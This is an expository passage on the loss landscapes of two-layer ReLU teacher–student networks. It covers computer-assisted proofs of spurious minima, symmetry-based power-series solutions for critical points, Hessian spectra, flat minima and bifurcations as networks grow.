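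Equivariance has another drawback besides spurious minima. *Drawback of Enforcing Equivariance and its Compensation* (2025) proves that the constraint reduces the range of functions a network of a given size can represent. This reduction cannot explain the failures in the teacher–student experiments, because the student could always represent the teacher's function.

Unconstrained networks can also learn a symmetry from data, which may be the easier part of their task. *Training Dynamics of Learning 3D-Rotational Equivariance* (2025) split the loss of three molecular models into a part caused by violations of rotational equivariance and the remaining prediction error. It computed Hessians for a subset of each model's weights after 500 training steps. The ratio of the largest to the smallest positive eigenvalue was about 10, 100 and 1,000 times smaller for the equivariance part in the three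 models, which makes that part easier for gradient descent to reduce.

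## Solving for the spurious minima of two-layer ReLU networks

Even without an equivariance constraint, a ReLU network with as many units as its teacher can have spurious minima. Safran and Shamir (2017) proved this in *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* for networks of 6 to 20 hidden units. The inputs were standard Gaussian, the teacher's weight vectors were perpendicular and of length one, and all outgoing weights were fixed at one. These assumptions are so favourable that researchers had hoped, in several earlier papers, to show that no spurious minima exist.

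### A computer-assisted proof

Safran and Shamir had a formula for the gradient of the expected loss, but no formula for the weights at which it is zero. They ran gradient descent until the gradient almost vanished, then proved that an exact minimum must lie close to the final weights. Let ε be the length of the gradient at those weights, λ the smallest Hessian eigenvalue and B a bound on the third derivatives nearby. Moving a distance t in any direction changes the loss by at least

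−εt + λt²/2 − Bt³/6.

If ε is small enough compared with λ and B, this expression is positive at some small distance r. The loss is then higher everywhere on the sphere of radius r than at its centre, so the loss reaches its minimum over the ball at an interior point, which is a local minimum. In every case r was below 0.000002, which is too short a distance for the loss to fall to zero, so the minimum is spurious. Safran and Shamir checked the conditions in arithmetic with guaranteed precision to rule out rounding errors.

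For each size, they started gradient descent from 1,000 random points, drawing each weight from a normal distribution with variance 1/d. The table shows how often a run ended at a verified spurious minimum.

| Hidden units | Runs ending at a spurious minimum | Average loss at these minima |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.3% | 0.025 |
| 8 | 12.6% | 0.021 |
| 10 | 34.6% | 0.022 |
| 12 | 58.5% | 0.021 |
| 15 | 80.3% | 0.024 |
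| 20 | 94% | 0.033 |

With fewer than six units, descent always seemed to reach a global minimum.

The theorem also covers networks with more inputs than hidden units, since adding zeros to the weight vectors gives a minimum of the larger problem. When the input dimension is high, it also covers most teachers with random Gaussian weights. Their weight vectors are nearly perpendicular and nearly equal in length, so the loss differs only slightly from the loss for a perpendicular teacher, and such a small change does not remove these minima.

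At six units, three of the 1,000 runs failed, and all three ended at the same minimum up to reordering. With one row per hidden unit, its weights are approximately

```
 0.987  -0.050  -0.050  -0.050  -0.050   0.308
-0.050   0.987  -0.050  -0.050  -0.050   0.308
-0.050  -0.050   0.987  -0.050  -0.050   0.308
-0.050  -0.050  -0.050   0.987  -0.050   0.308
-0.050  -0.050  -0.050  -0.050   0.987   0.308
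 0.225   0.225   0.225   0.225   0.225  -0.602
```

The matrix's 36 entries take only five different values. Safran and Shamir remarked on the "nice symmetric structure" of this and the other minima they found. In 2019, Arjevani and Field connected this structure with the symmetry of the teacher. The matrix has isotropy Δ(S_5 × S_1), so by the principle of symmetric criticality, five equations are enough to find it.

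### The loss in closed form

To write those equations down, we need the expected loss without the average over inputs. Expanding the square in the loss gives averages of products of two ReLU units. For standard Gaussian inputs, each of these is

κ(w, v) = E[φ(w·x)φ(v·x)] = ‖w‖‖v‖(sin θ + (π − θ)cos θ)/2π,

where θ is the angle between w and v. Only the component of x in the plane of w and v matters. Both units are active when this component lies in a wedge of angle π − θ, and integrating the product over the wedge gives the formula. For vectors of length one, κ is ½ if they point the same way, 1/(2π) ≈ 0.159 if they are perpendicular and 0 if they are opposite.

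For a student with weight vectors wᵢ and a teacher with weight vectors vᵢ, the loss is

L = ½ Σ κ(wᵢ, wⱼ) − Σ κ(wᵢ, vⱼ) + ½ Σ κ(vᵢ, vⱼ),

where each sum runs over all pairs (i, j). The derivative of κ(w, v) with respect to w is also explicit:

(‖v‖ sin θ · w/‖w‖ + (π − θ)v)/2π.

### Treating the dimension as a real number

In 2020, Arjevani and Field turned these formulas into a method for finding critical points in networks of any size. For the identity teacher, with as many hidden units as inputs, the method works as follows.

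1. Choose a subgroup of ΔS_d, the isotropy group of the teacher's weight matrix.
2. Write down the general matrix in its fixed-point subspace. As before, there are two unknowns for ΔS_d and five for Δ(S_{d−1} × S_1). For Δ(S_{d−2} × S_2), there are six.
3. Set the gradient at this matrix to zero, and treat d in the resulting equations as a real number.
4. Solve the equations in the limit d → ∞.
5. Extend the solution to finite d as a series in powers of 1/√d.

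The smallest case, ΔS_d, shows how this works. The matrix has a on the diagonal and b everywhere else, so all student vectors have length ν = √(a² + (d − 1)b²). Only three angles occur:

- α, between two student vectors, with cos α = (2ab + (d − 2)b²)/ν²;
- β, between a student vector and the teacher vector with the same index, with cos β = a/ν;
- γ, between a student vector and any other teacher vector, with cos γ = b/ν.

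Setting the diagonal and off-diagonal entries of the gradient to zero gives

(P + π)a + (π − α)(d − 1)b = π − β,

(P + π)b + (π − α)(a + (d − 2)b) = π − γ,

where P = (d − 1)(sin α − sin γ/ν) − sin β/ν. No matrix has 6.5 rows, but these equations still make sense at d = 6.5.

We now look for solutions in which, as d grows, a tends to a nonzero constant a₀ and b shrinks like e/d. The angles α and γ tend to 90°, so the second equation becomes (π/2)(a₀ + e) = π/2, which gives a₀ + e = 1. The first term of P is approximately (d − 1)(1 − 1/ν). It stays finite only if ν tends to 1, so a₀ must be 1 or −1.

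If a₀ = 1, then e = 0 and the solution is the teacher itself. If a₀ = −1, then e = 2, and the student vectors approach the teacher vectors with their signs reversed. The first equation then requires P to tend to zero, which determines the next term in a. The result is

a ≈ −1 + 2/d and b ≈ 2/d.

This solves the equations only in the limit, so Arjevani and Field used the implicit function theorem to extend the solution beyond it. The theorem applies when equations have a solution at one value of a parameter and the matrix of their derivatives with respect to the unknowns is invertible there. The solution then continues smoothly to nearby parameter values.

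We set s = 1/√d, so d = ∞ corresponds to s = 0. Substituting a = −1 + 2s² + s⁴A and b = 2s² + s⁴B and cancelling the common powers of s leaves two equations for A and B. At s = 0 their solution is A = 8/π − 4 and B = 4/π − 2, and the matrix of derivatives is invertible. A solution therefore exists for all large d, and it is a convergent power series in s. Half-integer powers of 1/d can appear because β is close to π, and if cos β = −1 + 2/d, then π − β is approximately 2/√d.

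Arjevani and Field proved convergence for sufficiently large d and suspect that the series converges from d = 3 onwards. For particular sizes, they solved the equations numerically with Newton's method, raising d in steps of 0.1 and using each solution as the starting point for the next.

At d = 6, the exact solution is a = −0.6634 and b = 0.3307, while the first two terms of the series give −0.6667 and 0.3333. The same family includes the spurious minimum of the equivariant three-unit network described above, where a = −0.318 and b = 0.659. For that minimum, the same two terms give −0.333 and 0.667.

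The first terms are not always so accurate. For the minimum that Safran and Shamir found at six units, the series for the bottom-right entry begins −1 + 5.36/d. At d = 6 these two terms give −0.11, but the correct value is −0.60.

### The families of minima

In 2021, Arjevani and Field repeated the calculation for other subgroups and obtained seven families, one of which consists of the global minima. They state that all seven consist of minima for d ≥ 9; showing this also requires the Hessian. In the limit of large d, each student vector equals the matching teacher vector or its negative, so the weight matrix is diagonal, with each diagonal entry either 1 or −1. The losses below omit terms of order d^(−3/2).

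| Isotropy | Limiting diagonal | Loss | Type | Copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ΔS_d | all 1 | 0 | global minimum | d! |
| ΔS_d | all −1 | 0.182 − 0.424/√d + 0.252/d | I | d! |
| Δ(S_{d−1} × S_1) | one −1, the rest 1 | 0.297/d | II | d · d! |
| Δ(S_{d−1} × S_1) | one 1, the rest −1 | 0.182 − 0.424/√d + 0.186/d | I | d · d! |
| Δ(S_{d−2} × S_2) | two −1, the rest 1 | 0.595/d | II | d! · d(d−1)/2 |
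| Δ(S_{d−2} × S_2) | two 1, the rest −1 | 0.182 − 0.424/√d + 0.120/d | I | d! · d(d−1)/2 |
| Δ(S_{d−3} × S_3) | three −1, the rest 1 | 0.892/d | II | d! · d(d−1)(d−2)/6 |

The number 0.182 is ½ − 1/π, 0.424 is 4/(3π) and 0.297 is ½ − 2/π². If the outgoing weights are also trainable, the rescaling symmetry of ReLU units turns each copy into a continuous family of minima with the same loss.

The type labels follow *Hidden Minima in Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (Arjevani, 2023). As d grows, the loss stays above a positive constant at type I minima and tends to zero at type II minima. By this definition, the global minima are also type II. Arjevani and Field (2020) used "type A" for the spurious family with isotropy ΔS_d and "type I" only for the one with isotropy Δ(S_{d−1} × S_1), but both families are now called type I. Arjevani also calls type I minima hidden, because training from standard random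 starting weights never finds them.

The minimum from the six-unit experiment belongs to the type II family with one reversed unit. In each type II family, the loss is about 0.297/d per reversed unit, so it falls as the network grows. Yet the average loss at the minima that Safran and Shamir found rose from 0.020 at nine units to 0.033 at twenty, where one reversed unit would give a loss of only about 0.015. Arjevani and Field point out that the average also depends on how often training reaches each family, and suggest the number of copies as a possible guide to that frequency. At d = 20, the family with three reversed units has 57 times as many copies as the family with one.

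### Why a reversed unit costs so little

If the last student unit points in the wrong direction and computes φ(−x_d) instead of φ(x_d), the student's output is too low by exactly x_d, because φ(z) − φ(−z) = z for every z. The other units can together supply this linear function.

Suppose each of the other units has a weight of 2/d on x_d. About half of them are active on a typical input, so together they add about (d/2)(2/d)x_d = x_d. The number of active units varies by about √d/2 from input to input, so their sum differs from x_d by about x_d/√d, which gives a loss of about 1/(2d).

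The student can reduce this error further. At the minimum, the reversed unit has weights of about 4/(πd) on the other inputs, and the other units have weights of about −4/(πd²) on each other's inputs. Together these add approximately

−(2/π) · sign(x_d) · (x₁ + … + x_{d−1})/d

to the output. This quantity is correlated with the remaining error and partly cancels it, which lowers the loss from 0.5/d to (½ − 2/π²)/d ≈ 0.297/d.

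### A type I minimum by hand

For the type I family with isotropy ΔS_d, the first terms of the series give a matrix simple enough to work with directly:

W = −I + (2/d)11ᵀ,

where 11ᵀ is the matrix with every entry equal to 1. Since (11ᵀ)² = d·11ᵀ, we have WWᵀ = I − (4/d)11ᵀ + (4/d)11ᵀ = I. The student vectors are therefore perpendicular and of length one, like the teacher's, and the student–student and teacher–teacher terms of the loss are equal. Their total is d/2 + d(d − 1)/(2π), from which we subtract the terms that pair a student vector with a teacher vector.

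For the d(d − 1) pairs with different indices, cos γ = 2/d. Expanding the formula for κ gives

κ = (1 + π/d + 2/d² + …)/2π,

so these pairs contribute d(d − 1)/(2π) + (d − 1)/2 + (d − 1)/(πd), apart from smaller terms.

For the d pairs with the same index, the vectors are almost opposite, with π − β ≈ 2/√d. At angles this close to π, κ is approximately (π − β)³/(6π) ≈ 4/(3πd^(3/2)), so these pairs contribute about 4/(3π√d) in total.

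Subtracting both contributions leaves

L = ½ − 1/π − 4/(3π√d) + 1/(πd) + …

The constant and the 1/√d term agree with the published series. The 1/d coefficient is 1/π ≈ 0.318 rather than the published 0.252, because W is not exactly the critical point. The critical point's off-diagonal entries are lower than W's by about 0.73/d². There are almost d² of these entries, all shifted in the same direction, and together the shifts lower the loss by about 0.066/d.

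The loss approaches its limit slowly. For this matrix, it is 0.077 at d = 10 and 0.142 at d = 100, and the limit is 0.182. Even the limit is small compared with the loss of a network that always returns the teacher's average output, which is about 0.17d.

The matrix also shows why the fit is so good. If m is the average of the coordinates of x, then Wx has the coordinates 2m − xᵢ. The student therefore returns what the teacher would return if every coordinate of x were reflected about m.

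Since φ(z) = (z + |z|)/2, the teacher's output is half the sum of the coordinates plus half the sum of their absolute values. Reflection does not change the sum of the coordinates, so the whole error comes from the absolute values. Their sum usually changes by an amount of order one, even when d is large, so the loss tends to a positive constant.

### A path from a linear network

Each column of W sums to one, as the teacher's do. Arjevani and Field used this condition in a second method, which starts from a linear network. They replaced ReLU with the leaky ReLU, which returns z for positive z and (1 − c)z for negative z. At c = 1 this is the ordinary ReLU, and at c = 0 the network is linear.

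The linear student's output depends only on the sum of its weight vectors. It matches the teacher whenever every column of the weight matrix sums to one, so the critical points form a very large flat set. Most of them do not continue to critical points when c becomes positive. Those that do must satisfy a system of equations smaller than the original problem. This system has one unknown for ΔS_d, three for Δ(S_{d−1} × S_1) and four for Δ(S_{d−2} × S_2). A path of critical points leads from a solution of this system to c = 1.

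The ends of the path are surprisingly close together. For the type II minimum at d = 6, three of the weights start at 0.983, −0.054 and −0.586 and end at 0.987, −0.050 and −0.602. Newton's method can therefore go directly from the linear network's solution to the ReLU network's, in at most three steps at d = 6. Arjevani and Field conjecture that such a path leads to every critical point whose isotropy group is conjugate to a subgroup of ΔS_d, but they have constructed paths only for particular families.

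### Limits of the method

The method needs a teacher with a large isotropy group. Arjevani and Field note that the same technique works for other teachers, but less symmetric teachers usually lead to more unknowns. Random teachers in high dimensions have minima close to those in the table, but these minima are only approximately symmetric, so no small system of equations describes them exactly. Students with more units than the teacher also need different tools.

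The closed form also requires an average over the whole input distribution. It holds for Gaussian inputs and, apart from a constant factor, for other rotation-invariant distributions. A finite training set normally breaks the symmetry between input coordinates, so the minima of its loss need not have the patterns in the table.

The power-series argument requires the expected loss to equal its Taylor series nearby. Because ReLU has a kink, this can fail where a student vector is parallel to another student vector or to a teacher vector, even though the loss has continuous second derivatives wherever no student vector is zero. The method therefore does not apply directly to isotropy groups that contain a swap of two rows alone, because a weight matrix unchanged by such a swap has two equal rows, which are parallel student vectors.

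Arjevani and Field found that critical points of this kind can form continuous families. For example, if all columns are equal, every student vector is a multiple of (1, …, 1). When the multiples are positive, weight can move from one unit to another, as it can between the two copies of a split unit. Arjevani describes a more general framework, based on the theory of distributions, that handles the kink and allows bias terms.

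Finally, the method handles one subgroup at a time, and even then it finds only solutions that have the assumed form in the limit. For example, the calculation for ΔS_d above misses the critical point with all weights equal, because that point's entries shrink like 1/√d.

Arjevani and Field also ran gradient descent from random points in the five-dimensional subspace for Δ(S_5 × S_1) at d = 6. It converged about equally often to four minima: the teacher, the type I minimum with isotropy ΔS_6, and the type I and type II minima with isotropy Δ(S_5 × S_1). These are exactly the four that the table predicts for this subspace. The result supports the list for that subgroup but does not prove it complete. The method does not simplify the search for minima without any symmetry, because their fixed-point subspace is the whole weight space.

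## Telling minima from saddles with the Hessian

Solving a few equations locates a symmetric critical point, but deciding whether it is a minimum or a saddle requires the Hessian. With d inputs and d hidden units, the Hessian is a d² × d² matrix. At d = 100 it has 100 million entries, and standard methods take on the order of d⁶ operations, about a trillion, to find its eigenvalues. In *Analytic Characterization of the Hessian in Shallow ReLU Models*, Arjevani and Field (2020) used the symmetry of the critical points to replace this matrix with a few small ones whose size does not depend on d. The teacher is again the identity, the inputs are Gaussian, and all outgoing weights equal one until stated otherwise.

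### Subspaces that the Hessian does not mix

A small change to the weight matrix W is also a d × d matrix, E. The Hessian H maps E to another matrix, HE, which is the first-order change in the gradient when the weights move from W to W + E. If HE = λE, then λ is an eigenvalue of H, and the loss has curvature λ in the direction E.

At a symmetric critical point, H commutes with every transformation g in the isotropy group, so H(gE) = g(HE). This property separated curvature along the fixed-point subspace from curvature across it. To split the second block further, we need *irreducible* subspaces. A subspace is irreducible if the group maps it into itself and it contains no smaller nonzero subspace with the same property.

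The simplest example is the space of vectors with d entries, on which S_d acts by reordering the entries. The constant vectors form an irreducible subspace of dimension 1, and the vectors whose entries sum to zero form another, of dimension d − 1. The second is irreducible because any nonzero vector in it has two unequal entries. Swapping them and subtracting the result from the original vector gives a multiple of a vector like (1, −1, 0, …, 0), whose reorderings span the whole subspace.

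Two irreducible subspaces are of the same kind if some invertible linear map from one to the other commutes with the group. Schur's lemma, a basic result of representation theory, then has three consequences for the Hessian when the group consists of permutations of this type:

- H does not mix subspaces of different kinds.
- If a kind occurs only once, H multiplies every matrix in that subspace by the same number.
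- If a kind occurs m times, H acts on the m copies through a single m × m matrix. Each eigenvalue of this small matrix counts once for every dimension of a copy.

The second consequence has a short proof. H is symmetric and maps the subspace into itself, so it has an eigenvector E there, with some eigenvalue λ. For any g in the group, H(gE) = g(HE) = λgE, so gE is also an eigenvector for λ. The group therefore maps the eigenspace for λ within the subspace into itself, and by irreducibility this eigenspace is the whole subspace. Grouping the irreducible subspaces by kind gives the *isotypic decomposition*.

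### Seven pieces for every d

For the isotropy group ΔS_d with d ≥ 4, the space of d × d matrices splits into seven irreducible pieces of four kinds. In the second row, x₁, …, x_d are any numbers that sum to zero.

| Perturbation E | Copies | Dimension of each |
|---|---|---|
| The same change to every diagonal entry, or the same change to every off-diagonal entry | 2 | 1 |
| x_i in diagonal position i, or x_i − x_j in each off-diagonal position (i, j), or x_i + x_j there | 3 | d − 1 |
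| Antisymmetric (E_ij = −E_ji), with every row summing to zero | 1 | (d − 1)(d − 2)/2 |
| Symmetric, with zeros on the diagonal and every row summing to zero | 1 | d(d − 3)/2 |

The dimensions add up to

2 + 3(d − 1) + (d − 1)(d − 2)/2 + d(d − 3)/2 = d².

At d = 10, the four kinds of perturbation have 2, 27, 36 and 35 dimensions, for a total of 100. The first kind makes up the fixed-point subspace, so its two eigenvalues are the ones a search inside that subspace would find. Perturbations of the second kind treat some units or inputs differently from others. The last two kinds contain most of the dimensions. They redistribute weight without changing the total in any row or column.

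The Hessian therefore has at most 2 + 3 + 1 + 1 = 7 distinct eigenvalues at a critical point with isotropy ΔS_d, whether d is 10 or 10,000. Smaller isotropy groups allow more distinct eigenvalues because they restrict H less. The limit is 12 for Δ(S_{d−1} × S_1) and 19 for Δ(S_{d−2} × S_2). For larger d, it is at most 22 for every group Δ(S_{d−q} × S_q) with q below d/2.

### One test matrix gives one eigenvalue

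The global minimum W = I is the easiest place to carry out the calculation. The error is zero there for every input, so the curvature in a direction E is the average squared first-order change in the output. Unit i is active when x_i > 0, and averaging over Gaussian inputs gives

(HE)_ij = ¼E_ij + ¼c_j + E_ji/(2π) for i ≠ j,

(HE)_ii = ¼E_ii + ¼c_i + (T − E_ii)/(2π),

where c_j is the sum of column j of E and T is the sum of its diagonal.

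Since H multiplies the whole antisymmetric piece by one number, any nonzero matrix in it will reveal that number. For d = 4, one choice is

```
 0   1  -1   0
-1   0   1   0
 1  -1   0   0
 0   0   0   0
```

For larger d, we can fill the remaining positions of E with zeros. Every column sums to zero, so the entry of HE in row 1, column 2 is ¼ − 1/(2π) ≈ 0.091. The same entry of E is 1, so the eigenvalue is about 0.091. At d = 20, this entry determines 171 of the 400 eigenvalues.

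For the symmetric piece we can use

```
 0   1   0  -1
 1   0  -1   0
 0  -1   0   1
-1   0   1   0
```

Now E_21 = +1 instead of −1, and the eigenvalue is ¼ + 1/(2π) ≈ 0.409.

The repeated kinds need small matrices. If E has a on the diagonal and b everywhere else, so does HE, with new values of a and b. The matrix that gives the new values is

```
1/2 + (d-1)/(2π)     (d-1)/4
      1/4          d/4 + 1/(2π)
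```

At d = 10 its eigenvalues are 1.462 and 3.129. The three copies of dimension d − 1 lead to a 3 × 3 matrix. One of its eigenvalues is again ¼ − 1/(2π), and the other two are the roots of

λ² − (d + 2)λ/4 + (d + 1 + 4/π − 4/π²)/16 = 0.

At d = 10 these eigenvalues are 0.272 and 2.728, each with multiplicity nine. The global minimum therefore has six distinct eigenvalues, all positive, instead of seven. The 100 eigenvalues sum to 50 because every diagonal entry of the Hessian is ½.

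At a spurious minimum the error is not zero, and the entries of the Hessian depend on the lengths of the student vectors and the angles between them. The same test matrices still work. Let H[ij, kl] be the second derivative of the loss with respect to W_ij and W_kl. The eigenvalue for the antisymmetric piece is then

H[12, 12] − H[12, 13] − H[12, 21] − H[12, 32] + 2H[12, 23].

For the type II family with one reversed unit, the same formula applies to the block of unreversed units. As d grows, the five second derivatives tend to ½, 0, 1/(2π), ¼ and 0, their values at the global minimum. Arjevani and Field substituted the power series for the weights into formulas of this kind and obtained each eigenvalue as a series in 1/√d.

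### A few large eigenvalues and many small ones

The leading terms of these series are the same for the global minima and the known spurious families. Arjevani lists them for the first layer alone. The table gives their values at d = 20 alongside actual eigenvalues at three minima. The eigenvalues at the global minimum come from the equations above, and those at the spurious minima come from the numerical tables of Arjevani and Field. A range means that several distinct eigenvalues share a leading term.

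| Leading term | Multiplicity | Value at d = 20 | Global minimum | Type I, isotropy ΔS_20 | Type II, isotropy Δ(S_19 × S_1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ¼ − 1/(2π) | d(d − 1)/2 = 190 | 0.091 | 0.091 | 0.034–0.079 | 0.055–0.090 |
| ¼ | d − 1 = 19 | 0.250 | 0.261 | 0.171 | 0.213–0.243 |
| ¼ + 1/(2π) | d(d − 3)/2 = 170 | 0.409 | 0.409 | 0.353 | 0.382–0.394 |
| d/(2π) − 0.347 | 1 | 2.836 | 2.979 | 2.965 | 2.977 |
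| d/4 + ¼ | d − 1 = 19 | 5.250 | 5.239 | 5.182 | 5.198–5.223 |
| d/4 + 0.847 | 1 | 5.847 | 5.704 | 5.611 | 5.686 |

At each of these minima, 379 of the Hessian's 400 eigenvalues are below 0.42 and the other 21 are above 2.8. In general, d + 1 eigenvalues grow linearly with d, and the rest stay close to three small positive constants.

Most of the large eigenvalues correspond to changing every unit's weight on one input by the same amount, with one such direction for each input. If each of the d weights on input j rises by 1/√d, the weights move a distance of one. About half of the units are active, so the output changes by roughly (√d/2)x_j, and the average square of this change is d/4. The remaining large eigenvalue comes from raising all the diagonal weights together. ReLU outputs are never negative, so these changes also add up, and the average square is about d/(2π). In most other directions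 the columns of E sum to zero, and the effects of the different units largely cancel.

At the global minimum, the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian is roughly 2.75d times the smallest for large d. This slows gradient descent, because the largest eigenvalue limits the step size while the smallest determines how fast the slowest direction converges.

In 2021, Arjevani and Field plotted the leading terms against computed eigenvalues and described the approximation as good even for small networks. The table supports this for the large eigenvalues, where the errors are below 5%. But for the smallest eigenvalue at the type I minimum, the leading term predicts 0.091 and the actual value is 0.034. Even at d = 100 the actual value is only 0.062, because the error shrinks like 1/√d.

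The point is a minimum if that smallest eigenvalue is positive. All the leading terms are positive, so every family in the table consists of minima when d is large enough, but small values of d need the full calculation. At d = 10, the smallest eigenvalues are 0.017 for the type I family with isotropy ΔS_10 and 0.032 for the type II family with one reversed unit, so both are minima. According to the 2020 theorem, the type I family with isotropy Δ(S_{d−1} × S_1) has only positive eigenvalues for d ≥ 6, but the paper's numerical table lists an eigenvalue of −0.006 at d = 6, which would make that critical point a saddle. The 2021 theorem applies from d = 9, where the computed eigenvalues are all positive.

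Training usually stops near a critical point instead of exactly on it, so the symmetry is only approximate. To test the effect, Arjevani and Field added Gaussian noise to every weight of the type II minimum at d = 20. The eigenvalues spread out into clusters around their original values. Because none of the eigenvalues is zero, the minimum also persists under small changes to the teacher.

The results also extend to networks with more inputs than hidden units. With k hidden units, each input with zero teacher weights adds k eigenvalues to the Hessian. At the global minimum, k − 1 of these equal ¼ and one equals (k + 1)/4. The additional eigenvalues at the spurious minima are also positive, so those points remain minima.

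### Training the outgoing weights

The 2021 theorem covers networks whose outgoing weights can also change. The Hessian then has d² + d eigenvalues, and Arjevani and Field showed that d of them are zero up to terms of order d^(−1/2). These d eigenvalues are exactly zero because of the rescaling symmetry of ReLU units. The critical points are still minima when all the other eigenvalues are positive, because the loss is constant along the d corresponding directions and curves upwards in the rest.

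The outgoing weights add one more piece of dimension 1 and one of dimension d − 1, so a critical point with isotropy ΔS_d can have up to nine distinct eigenvalues. Most of the leading terms do not change, but d − 1 of the eigenvalues near 0.091 double to about 0.182, and the eigenvalue that grew like d/(2π) now grows like d/π.

The doubling can be explained at the global minimum, where raising the outgoing weight of unit i has the same first-order effect on the output as raising its diagonal weight. Moving both by 1/√2 is a step of length one, and it changes the output √2 times as much as a unit step in either weight alone. The curvature scales with the square of this change, so it doubles. Raising one weight and lowering the other by the same amount has no first-order effect on the output, which gives the zero eigenvalue.

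### Flat minima

Machine-learning researchers have long debated whether curvature explains why trained networks perform well on new data. One conjecture is that flat minima, where the loss rises slowly in every direction, generalize better than sharp ones, partly because small errors in the weights increase the loss less. If this is right, training that favoured flat minima would also favour minima that generalize well.

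Arjevani and Field argue that, in their model, flatness cannot distinguish global from spurious minima if it depends only on the Hessian's eigenvalues. Both kinds of minima have the same spectrum up to terms of order d^(−1/2), so for large d the eigenvalues hardly distinguish a student that reproduces the teacher from one that does not.

The results at d = 20 are even less favourable to the conjecture. When the 400 eigenvalues at each minimum are listed in increasing order, every eigenvalue at either spurious minimum is lower than the one in the same position at the global minimum. The eigenvalues sum to 200 at the global minimum, about 194 at the type II minimum and about 178 at the type I minimum. The losses, in the same order, are 0, about 0.011 (somewhat below the leading estimate of 0.297/d) and about 0.10. The type I minimum is therefore the flattest of the three and has the highest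 loss, and ranking the minima by their largest eigenvalue gives the same order. A preference for low curvature also cannot explain why training from standard random weights finds type II minima and avoids type I minima.

The theorem applies to the leading terms of the spectrum. The smaller terms differ between families, and Arjevani later used these smaller terms to tell type I minima from type II. The Hessian also describes only the immediate surroundings of a minimum. Two minima with the same eigenvalues can have basins of very different sizes, and Arjevani and Field note that other measures of basin width might distinguish them.

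When the outgoing weights are trainable, the Hessian's spectrum depends on how the weights are scaled as well as on the function the network computes. For example, doubling a unit's incoming weights and halving its outgoing weight divides the curvature with respect to the incoming weights by four and multiplies that of the outgoing weight by four, without changing the function. The 2021 theorem avoids this ambiguity because it applies to the Hessian at a point where all outgoing weights equal one.

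The model also differs from the usual setting for the conjecture, in which researchers compare minima that fit a finite training set about equally well and measure how they perform on new data. In this model the loss is an average over all possible inputs, so training and test error are the same, and the training loss alone is enough to identify a spurious minimum. The result refutes the claim that low curvature by itself indicates a good minimum, but it does not test whether flatness helps to choose between networks that fit the same finite data.

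## How spurious minima appear and how extra neurons remove them

As a network grows, a symmetric critical point can keep its symmetry while one of its Hessian eigenvalues changes sign. If that eigenvalue goes from negative to positive and no others are negative, the saddle becomes a minimum. The type II family with one reversed unit turns into spurious minima this way when teacher and student grow together. Adding units to the student alone can turn these minima back into saddles.

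### A transition between five and six units

The type II critical point with isotropy Δ(S_{d−1} × S_1) exists for every d ≥ 3. It is always a minimum within its five-dimensional fixed-point subspace, but in the full weight space it is a saddle for d ≤ 5 and a minimum for d ≥ 6. In 2021, Arjevani and Field located this change at d ≈ 5.71.

Here d is again a real number in the five equations for the critical point. The small matrices that give the Hessian eigenvalues also depend continuously on d, so an eigenvalue can reach zero between two network sizes. The eigenvalue that changes sign comes from a 5 × 5 matrix and has multiplicity d − 2 in an actual network, where d is an integer. It gives three negative eigenvalues at d = 5 and four positive ones at d = 6.

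In *Equivariant Bifurcation, Quadratic Equivariants, and Symmetry Breaking*, Arjevani and Field (2021) report that the same family changes stability at about 5.58. The 5.71 figure comes from a model with trainable outgoing weights, but this difference between the models cannot explain the gap between the figures. Near a critical point, a small change to an outgoing weight has the same effect as lengthening or shortening the unit's incoming vector, so it cannot create or remove a direction of descent.

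Both values agree with Safran and Shamir's experiments, in which spurious minima first appeared at six units, and then only rarely.

### Losing stability with a sign symmetry

A bifurcation is a change in the number or stability of critical points as a parameter varies. The earlier two-variable example with the term ct² + t⁴ has the simplest kind that symmetry produces. When c becomes negative, the symmetric point t = 0 loses stability and two new minima appear at t = ±√(−c/2). The function stays symmetric under t → −t, but this symmetry swaps the two minima, so neither is symmetric by itself. Physicists call this spontaneous symmetry breaking.

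The symmetry excludes a t³ term, which would change sign with t, so the t⁴ term stops the descent and the new points are minima. Larger permutation groups allow a cubic term, which changes the outcome.

### The S₃ case

The sign change in the type II family affects perturbations that behave like lists of d − 1 numbers with sum zero, which S_{d−1} reorders. Mathematicians call this space the standard representation of the group. For S_3 it is a plane, small enough for a complete calculation. Up to third order and a choice of scale, the loss near the symmetric point, relative to its value there, is

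ℓ(x) = ½μ(x₁² + x₂² + x₃²) + ⅓(x₁³ + x₂³ + x₃³), with x₁ + x₂ + x₃ = 0.

Here μ is the curvature at the origin. Reordering the coordinates leaves both sums unchanged. Reversing every sign would change the cubic sum, but no reordering turns (2, −1, −1) into (−2, 1, 1), so permutation symmetry allows the cubic term. The cubic term's gradient adds a quadratic term to the gradient flow equations.

Along the line x = s(2, −1, −1), the loss is 3μs² + 2s³, which has critical points at s = 0 and s = −μ. By symmetry, there are three critical points besides the origin, −μ(2, −1, −1) and its reorderings. At each of them, the curvature is −μ along the line through the origin and 3μ perpendicular to it. These have opposite signs whether μ is positive or negative, so all three points are saddles.

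When μ is positive, the origin is a minimum surrounded by three saddles. As μ falls to zero, the saddles move toward the origin and meet there. When μ is negative, the origin is a maximum and each saddle has passed through to the opposite side of it, but no new minimum appears.

The minimum is already hard to find before it disappears. The saddles lie about 2.45μ from the origin, and the loss at the saddles is only μ³ higher than at the origin. At μ = 0.1, the dip is 0.001 deep and the saddles are 0.24 away. This may be why descent reached the spurious minimum so rarely at six units, just above the transition.

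The same calculation works for larger groups. On a standard representation of dimension m, the m curvatures at any point add up to mμ. The cubic term contributes nothing to this sum, because its contribution is an invariant linear function, and the only such function on this space is zero. At a new critical point where the cubic term is not zero, the curvature along the line through the origin is −μ. The other m − 1 curvatures therefore add up to (m + 1)μ, so at least one of them has the opposite sign. Arjevani and Field extended this conclusion to critical points where the cubic term is zero, building on earlier work by Ihrig and Golubitsky and by Chossat, Lauterbach and Melbourne.

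### Where the spurious minima come from

The type II critical point exists before the transition as a saddle with the same isotropy group, and it becomes a minimum when many other saddles pass through it at once. Arjevani and Field conclude that these spurious minima do not arise by spontaneous symmetry breaking. The spurious minima cannot branch off the global minima, because every Hessian eigenvalue at a global minimum is at least ¼ − 1/(2π) at every size. They "break symmetry" only in the sense that their weights have less symmetry than those of the global minimum.

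For the six-unit network, the relevant group is S_5, and the theory predicts 15 saddles around the minimum. Five lie in directions like (4, −1, −1, −1, −1) and ten in directions like (3, 3, −2, −2, −2). The theory assumes a typical bifurcation, but the real network is only near one, because d must be a whole number and so jumps from 5 to 6. Arjevani and Field found numerically that the branches along these directions meet the type II point at d ≈ 5.58.

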